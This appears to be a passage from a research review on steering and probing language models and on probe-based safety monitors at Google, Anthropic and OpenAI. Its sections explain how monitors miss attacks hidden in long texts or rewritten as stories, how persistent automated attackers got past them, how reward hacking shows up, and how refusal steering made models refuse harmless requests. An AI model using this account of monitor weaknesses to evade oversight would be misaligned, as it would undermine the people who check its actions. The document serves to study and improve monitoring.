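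This seems to conflict with Ong and colleagues' finding that the similarity between two directions does little to predict side effects. But they studied many behaviours, and refusal may be unusually easy to predict from one direction. The strong correlations are also based on few vectors, about nine for the smallest model, judging from the statistics.

Li and colleagues then removed each steering vector v's overlap with the refusal direction r, using v′ = v − (v · r)r. This reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, whereas it should have eliminated most of the change if the refusal direction alone were responsible. The overlap therefore causes some of the effect, but far less than it predicts. Li and colleagues suggest that v′ still overlaps with other refusal directions, or that later layers turn part of it back into the refusal direction. Either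 way, a developer can't make a vector safe just by making it perpendicular to the known refusal direction.

### Leaving harmless inputs alone

A more accurate label does not prevent every side effect of steering. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a refusal vector made from pairs in which the same harmless request is followed once by a refusal and once by a willing reply. Harmfulness does not differ within a pair, so "refusal" is a fair name for the difference. Adding the vector to every input still made the model noticeably worse on harmless requests, because it pushes the model to refuse whatever the user asks.

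Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the push depend on the input. They replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a new one from each activation:

x′ = x + λΔx

Here λ is the steering strength. Training aims to make Δx close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r for malicious ones.

To achieve the first aim, they collect activations from many harmless requests and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. They restrict Δ to respond only to those directions and, within that restriction, choose the Δ that best reproduces r on malicious examples.

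For example, suppose every harmless request in the sample has an activation whose second number is 0, such as (5, 0) or (3, 0), and malicious requests have the activation (5, 2). The matrix can ignore the first number and multiply r by half of the second. Harmless requests are then not steered, and malicious ones are steered by exactly r. But the method protects only inputs that resemble the harmless sample. If the sample contained no fiction and a harmless story has the activation (4, 2), the story is also steered by the full r.

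AlphaSteer worked well in the published tests. Before steering, the three models answered 92%, 97% and 82% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. With AlphaSteer they answered 91%, 96% and 79%. Adding the plain refusal vector to every input reduced the rates to 4%, 72% and 6%. AlphaSteer hardly changed mathematics scores. On average, the models blocked between 21% and 48% of disguised harmful requests without steering, and between 92% and 98% with AlphaSteer.

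Sheng and colleagues also tested an older method that adds the refusal vector only when an activation looks malicious. With this method, the three models answered 76% to 94% of the safe questions but scored zero on both mathematics tests, where they had previously scored between 44% and 96%. The researchers think the method classified the mathematics problems as malicious. The check for malicious activations is a monitor, and each of its false alarms causes a refusal. The safe questions did little to reveal this problem because they tested responses to alarming words, while the false alarms came from a different kind of text.

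Other work changes how steering is applied. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) compares simply adding the probe direction to the activations with a "dual" method that accounts for how activations translate into word probabilities. The dual method disturbed unrelated concepts less, even when the probe direction was imperfect.

### Choosing features before steering

Developers who steer with SAE features could avoid some side effects by choosing better features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the directions in an SAE predict how strongly a developer must steer with a feature to have an effect. They defined this as the lowest tested strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

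Features whose directions had many close neighbours needed less steering strength. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.546 on Gemma 2 9B (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). It was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B (−0.16 to −0.27) and disappeared in a late layer of the smaller Gemma model. On Qwen3 8B, the number of close neighbours predicted whether steering with a feature would work at all, but not how much strength it needed.

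Khan and colleagues think that steering one feature also steers its neighbours. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.5, adding 4 units along the first also adds 2 units along the second. Neighbours that also promote refusal strengthen the intended effect, but they may have other effects too, so the features that are easiest to steer could have the most side effects. Khan and colleagues leave off-target effects to later work.

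Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured side effects by counting how many other features in a later layer change when someone steers. In GPT-2, features with crowded directions disturbed more of the others (rank correlation 0.466). In Llama 3.1 8B, how strongly a feature's direction acts on the output words was a better predictor. Duan then combined several such measurements to pick features likely to disturb few others. On Llama, the chosen features disturbed about a quarter fewer others than those with the worst predictions, for the same size of effect. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference was only 4%.

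This kind of screening takes little compute and could narrow the choice of features. But developers can't use it to predict whether steering with a feature will make the model refuse questions about Spanish, because steering that disturbs fewer features may not change fewer behaviours.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

A probe's direction may not work for steering, even if the probe has a high AUROC. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers. The first is deceit plus formality, and the second is formality alone. The deceptive and honest training texts are equally formal on average, so the difference between their means is (1, 0).

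Suppose a model represents deceit along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1). The direction (1, 0) is then a poor detector of deceit, because an honest but very formal letter at (3, 3) scores 3, while an informal lie at (1, 0) scores only 1. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the formality and gives the correct scores, 0 and 1. For steering, however, (1, 0) is the better direction, because adding it increases deceit by one unit and changes nothing else. Adding (1, −1) increases deceit by two units and reduces formality by one, so steering with the better detector also makes the text less formal.

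Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a range of directions given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

where m is the difference between the class means, Σ describes how activations vary together within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along m. Lowering λ makes w correct more for the variation within each class, as the direction (1, −1) does in the example.

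The experiments compared the directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's word predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between means reached 0.60 to 0.89. But steering with the best truthfulness detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between means. In a check across ten layers, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between means than the best detector in 59 of 60 cases.

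The gap is not always large. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference between means. The directions were also calculated with the formula, so an ordinary trained probe might behave somewhat differently.

A direction can also steer badly because the rest of the model barely uses it. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the best vectors for continents raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Vectors for whether a number is odd or even typically changed that probability by less than 0.01. The paper argues that a concept can be present in the activations and still not steer the model if its direction doesn't line up with the directions that determine the output.

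*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that restricts a probe to directions that strongly affect later computation. The restriction lowered the probes' median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but substantially improved steering. The unrestricted probes had therefore relied partly on information that helps with prediction but has little influence on what the model does.

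Sadeghi and Becker's last experiment also shows that a direction can have a misleading name even when steering with it works. They built an "unknown" direction by comparing factual questions for which none of a model's six answers was correct with those for which at least one was. Steering towards "unknown" should make a model admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer. It did so for 18% to 44% of the wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, but for only 2% to 5% of those it repeated nearly every time. The labelling is probably the reason. In 68% to 92% of the "unknown" examples, the model had already declined to answer, so the direction mostly separates questions the model declines from questions it gets right. Confident mistakes, which a developer would most want to prevent, were a small part of the data.

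The opposite inference, from steering to detection, is just as risky. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse, which supports calling it "refusal" when it is used for steering. But if a developer uses the same direction to monitor for harmful requests, a harmful request that the model is about to answer may have a low projection onto it, because the model isn't going to refuse. The monitor would then flag requests the model already declines and miss the harmful ones it answers.

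## What happens when probes monitor real traffic

Google monitors traffic to its Gemini models with probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results, published in January 2026, informed the probes Google deployed. They measured errors separately on nine kinds of text, which shows where each design fails.

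### Attacks and the requests that resemble them

One of the attacks in the data is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", a question about how to insert malicious commands into a website's database. One of the harmless requests is about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in the software Apache Struts. Both are questions about how a named technique works. Programmers also ask Gemini to look for weaknesses in their own code, and an attacker with a copy of that code could send the same request. Neither a probe nor a human labeller can tell two identical requests apart, so a monitor given only the request will always make some errors. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short examples, but Kramár and colleagues still suspect that wrong labels explain some of the errors they measured.

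Four of the nine test sets contain only harmless texts and measure false alarms. They cover ordinary coding requests, security questions that look like attacks, conversations about security that never turn malicious, and very long coding requests. The other five contain only attacks and measure misses. These are short attacks, attacks buried in long texts, conversations that turn malicious over several messages, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

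To set the threshold, the researchers counted a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary requests as ten times as bad as missing 1% of attacks, and 25 times as bad as a 1% false-positive rate on security questions. Attacks are so rare in real traffic that a few false alarms per thousand ordinary requests would outnumber the correct ones.

These weights make a large difference. An earlier version of the work gave misses only a fifth as much weight. With that weighting, the design the researchers eventually preferred raised fewer false alarms on ordinary requests (0.2% instead of 0.7%) but missed more of the attacks rewritten as stories (70% instead of 42%).

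### A short attack in a very long text

Each long test text is mostly code from public repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack versions, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

A plain average of the token scores can hide a short attack in a long message. Suppose an attack of 50 tokens scores 10 on each token, every other token scores −1, and the probe fires when the average is above 0. In a message of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe fires. In a message of 900,000 tokens, the probe doesn't fire because the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack.

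An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise and takes a weighted average of their scores. If it gives each token of the attack 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack receives 99% of the total weight in the short message, and the score is 9.9. In the long message, there are so many ordinary tokens that the attack receives only 0.8% of the weight, and the score is −0.91.

Taking the highest score instead of an average solves this problem, because the attack scores 10 no matter how much code surrounds it. But it causes more false alarms on long texts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless 100-token message has a 0.01% chance of triggering a false alarm and a 900,000-token one has a 59% chance.

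As a compromise, the preferred probe computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. A single stray token is less likely to trigger it, while a 50-token attack completely fills many of the windows.

The table shows the errors for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to judge the texts itself. The "highest tokens" probe computes 20 scores for each token, takes the maximum of each score over the text, and adds the 20 maxima.

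| Test set | Plain average | Attention | Attention, with long training texts | Ten-token stretches | Highest tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **False alarms** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 9.8% | 19.7% |
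| Long coding requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| **Misses** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long texts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 20.9% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 38.5% | 20.7% |

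In tests by Kramár and colleagues, an ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long texts and raised no false alarms on the long coding requests. This doesn't match their statement that attention probes fire too often on long texts, which could happen if a few harmless tokens received a very large weight. The probes that did fire too often were among those that take a maximum. The one in the table flagged 82% of the long harmless texts, and a version that adds up fewer maxima flagged 8%.

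A well-trained linear probe might do better here than the plain average did. The researchers had tuned their training procedure for larger probes, and on other datasets their linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with roughly 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. Better training would probably help with jailbreaks, but it would not remove the dilution in long texts.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The percentages for security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably has 61 conversations, and 4.9% and 11.5% would be three and seven false alarms. The researchers also could not reliably distinguish between their best few designs.

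### What more varied training data can fix

Adding long texts to the training data almost eliminated the attention probe's misses on long attacks but caused a few more false alarms. It also made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for texts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the chips' memory. The probe with ten-token stretches did nearly as well without any long training texts, so a developer can sometimes handle a distribution shift by changing how the probe combines token scores.

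That change helped much less with conversations that turn malicious. The training data contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 such conversations, and the preferred probe missed 26% of those in the test set. More examples might help, but the experiments don't test this.

They also don't show how much the hard negatives contributed, because no experiment removed only those examples. The best evidence on that point is still Kale and Vishwanath's controlled test with prompt injections. The preferred Gemini probe still flagged 6.7% of the security questions, about ten times its rate on ordinary coding requests. Security professionals would therefore see far more false alarms than other users, and an average over all traffic would hide this difference.

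Attackers can also keep trying. In a separate experiment, an automated attacker rewrote harmful requests until the monitor missed them and Gemini gave a harmful answer. With the best instructions for the attacker, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. Telling the attacker which earlier attempts had failed, and why, worked no better than starting again, so an attacker needs persistence more than knowledge of the monitor. The miss rate per message therefore understates the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

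### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

When attacks were rewritten as stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many as the preferred probe did. But having Gemini read every request would cost more than 10,000 times as much as running the probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe and Gemini in a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends requests with scores in between to Gemini.

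The best version had a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Gemini for everything. The share of cases sent to Gemini is 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. The advantage is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers identified the best operating point from the test results.

A cascade can correct the probe only when the probe's score falls in the middle range, between the two thresholds. If an attack scores below the lower threshold, the cascade doesn't send it to Gemini. In the earlier example with a plain average, the long text containing an attack scored −0.999 and a long harmless text scored −1. To send the attack to Gemini, the developer would have to widen the middle range until it included practically every long harmless text, which would eliminate the savings.

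Gemini also can't correct the error when a harmless request scores above the upper threshold, because the system flags the request without asking Gemini. Asking Gemini helps only when it is more accurate than the probe. Gemini raised false alarms on 14% of the security questions, twice as many as the preferred probe, so sending all of those questions to Gemini could increase false alarms.

### Anthropic's probe on the model's answers

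Anthropic built a similar cascade to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear probe monitors the answer as Claude writes it. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model fine-tuned for this task scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's.

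Monitoring an unfinished answer creates a labelling problem, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to score each token before the answer is finished. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. If every token takes the label of its exchange, the paragraph appears in the training data once as "harmful" and once as "harmless". An ordinary probe would learn to give the paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

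Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score cannot trigger the alarm. During training, they weight the loss at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score, so a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. A harmless paragraph in a harmful answer can therefore keep its low score even though it is labelled "harmful". In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalises any passage that the probe scores as harmful.

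On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, the resulting probe did nearly as well as the separate language model when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chat. Using the two together worked better than either alone, probably because their mistakes were less alike than those of two separate language models. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, a problem similar to the one Google had with harmless security questions.

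The researchers ran the full system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. In a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 exchanges marked for refusal.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Even if all 500 refusals were mistakes, though, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%. The refusal rate also doesn't measure misses, since a system that never refused anything would have an even lower one.

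The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's original 2025 system. But among the four newer systems it compares, a cascade without a probe refused only 0.036% of traffic, while using about eight times as much computation. The traffic may have differed between the systems, but these results suggest that the main benefit of adding the probe was to reduce computation.

Evidence about misses comes from deliberate attacks. Over about 1,700 hours, people made 198,000 attempts to find a method that would get the system with the probe to answer eight dangerous questions in detail. They found one method that worked on more than five questions and none that worked on all eight. In 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe, attackers had found five methods that worked on more than five questions. At that rate, we would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and chance alone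 would produce one or none almost half of the time. The results are good, but they can't show that the probe made the system more secure. They also don't measure recall on real traffic, because the attackers knew they were testing a defence.

### Looking for misses among the cases nobody flagged

OpenAI uses probes to monitor its models' activity inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of monitoring, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and then a human response. OpenAI reportedly also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the system did not flag.

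Reviewing only the flagged cases is not enough to measure recall. Suppose agents take a million actions, the probes flag 10,000, and reviewers confirm that 300 of those are harmful. The developer now knows that 3% of the flagged actions are harmful, but not whether the probes missed ten harmful actions or ten thousand among the other 990,000.

A random 5% sample of the unflagged actions contains 49,500 actions. If reviewers find ten harmful ones in it, the developer can estimate that the probe missed about 200 in total. The probe caught 300, so its estimated recall is 300/500, or 60%. With only ten misses in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 76%. If the reviewers find none, the probe probably missed fewer than 60, and its recall is probably above 83%.

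The sample has to be large because harmful actions are rare. If the developer reviewed only 1,000 unflagged actions and found nothing harmful, the probe could still have missed almost 3,000 harmful actions. She could save work by checking only the actions that scored just below the threshold, but she would overlook the harmful actions that scored far below it, which are also the ones a cascade can't correct.

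Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless actions harmful, they will flag about 50 harmless actions in the sample along with the ten harmful ones, and the estimated number of misses will rise from 200 to about 1,200. Checking those 60 cases a second time would fix this. Harmful actions that reviewers overlook are harder to notice, especially if the reviewer is a language model that misses the same cases as the probe.

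Random review is better for measuring the monitor than for stopping a particular incident. A single harmful action that the probes miss has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If an agent takes 20 such actions and each is sampled independently, reviewers have a 64% chance of seeing at least one, though perhaps only after the damage is done.

OpenAI also tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests can measure recall with far fewer reviews because the developer already knows which cases are harmful. However, they cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has seen or imagined.

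In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team judged that its own tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with treating probes as one layer among several.

### When another model provides the answers

A developer can also monitor conversations without a probe, by prompting the model to assess them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then writes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and explains the assessment in one sentence. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

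The method doesn't use a direction that a developer could mislabel, and a reviewer can check the one-sentence explanation. But the assessment comes after the response, so it can't prevent that response by itself. A conversation that misleads Claude about a user's purpose may also distort Claude's assessment of the conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier is a language model with its own instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two models. It would equal recall only if the classifier flagged every harmful conversation and no others.

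Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 900 are harmful, and misses another 225 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000, including 720 of the harmful ones. If self-assessment also catches 180 of the 225 that the classifier missed, its true recall is 900/1,125, or 80%. If the two models tend to miss the same conversations and self-assessment catches only 22 of the 225, its true recall is 66%. Its agreement with the classifier is 78% in both cases.

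In the first case, the 180 extra catches would count as false alarms. Something like this may happen in practice, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. To find out how often it happens, people would have to review random samples of the conversations flagged only by self-assessment, only by the classifier, and by neither.

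The probes discussed above also depend on other models' judgements. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in their main experiments on another classifier's scores, and used language models to judge whether attacks had obtained harmful answers. Training on the original labels worked about equally well, but a language model had produced the original training data too, and this comparison would not reveal errors common to both sets of labels. Kramár and colleagues used a language model to check that attacks rewritten as stories still led to harmful answers, since not flagging a harmless rewrite would have counted as a miss.

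The same question arises when the company Goodfire reports, in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), that its probes generalise well and catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the monitored model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by a shortcut, such as stealing the answers. Goodfire found a direction for it by taking the difference between class means on simple, artificial code examples.

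Goodfire again has an interest in the result. An independent test would need to show which of the extra alarms are correct, because a probe that fires more often will always flag some cases that another monitor doesn't. It would also need a clear definition of reward hacking. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models, but its examples range from copying memorised solutions to reasoning about hidden tests, which a model might do and still solve the problem properly.

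To check whether the direction was named correctly, Goodfire looked for ordinary web texts that strongly activate it. One described computers built to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information. These examples make it less likely that the direction only reflects quirks of the artificial code. But both texts only describe cheating, so a monitor built on this direction could raise a false alarm when a model honestly reports that a test is easy to cheat.
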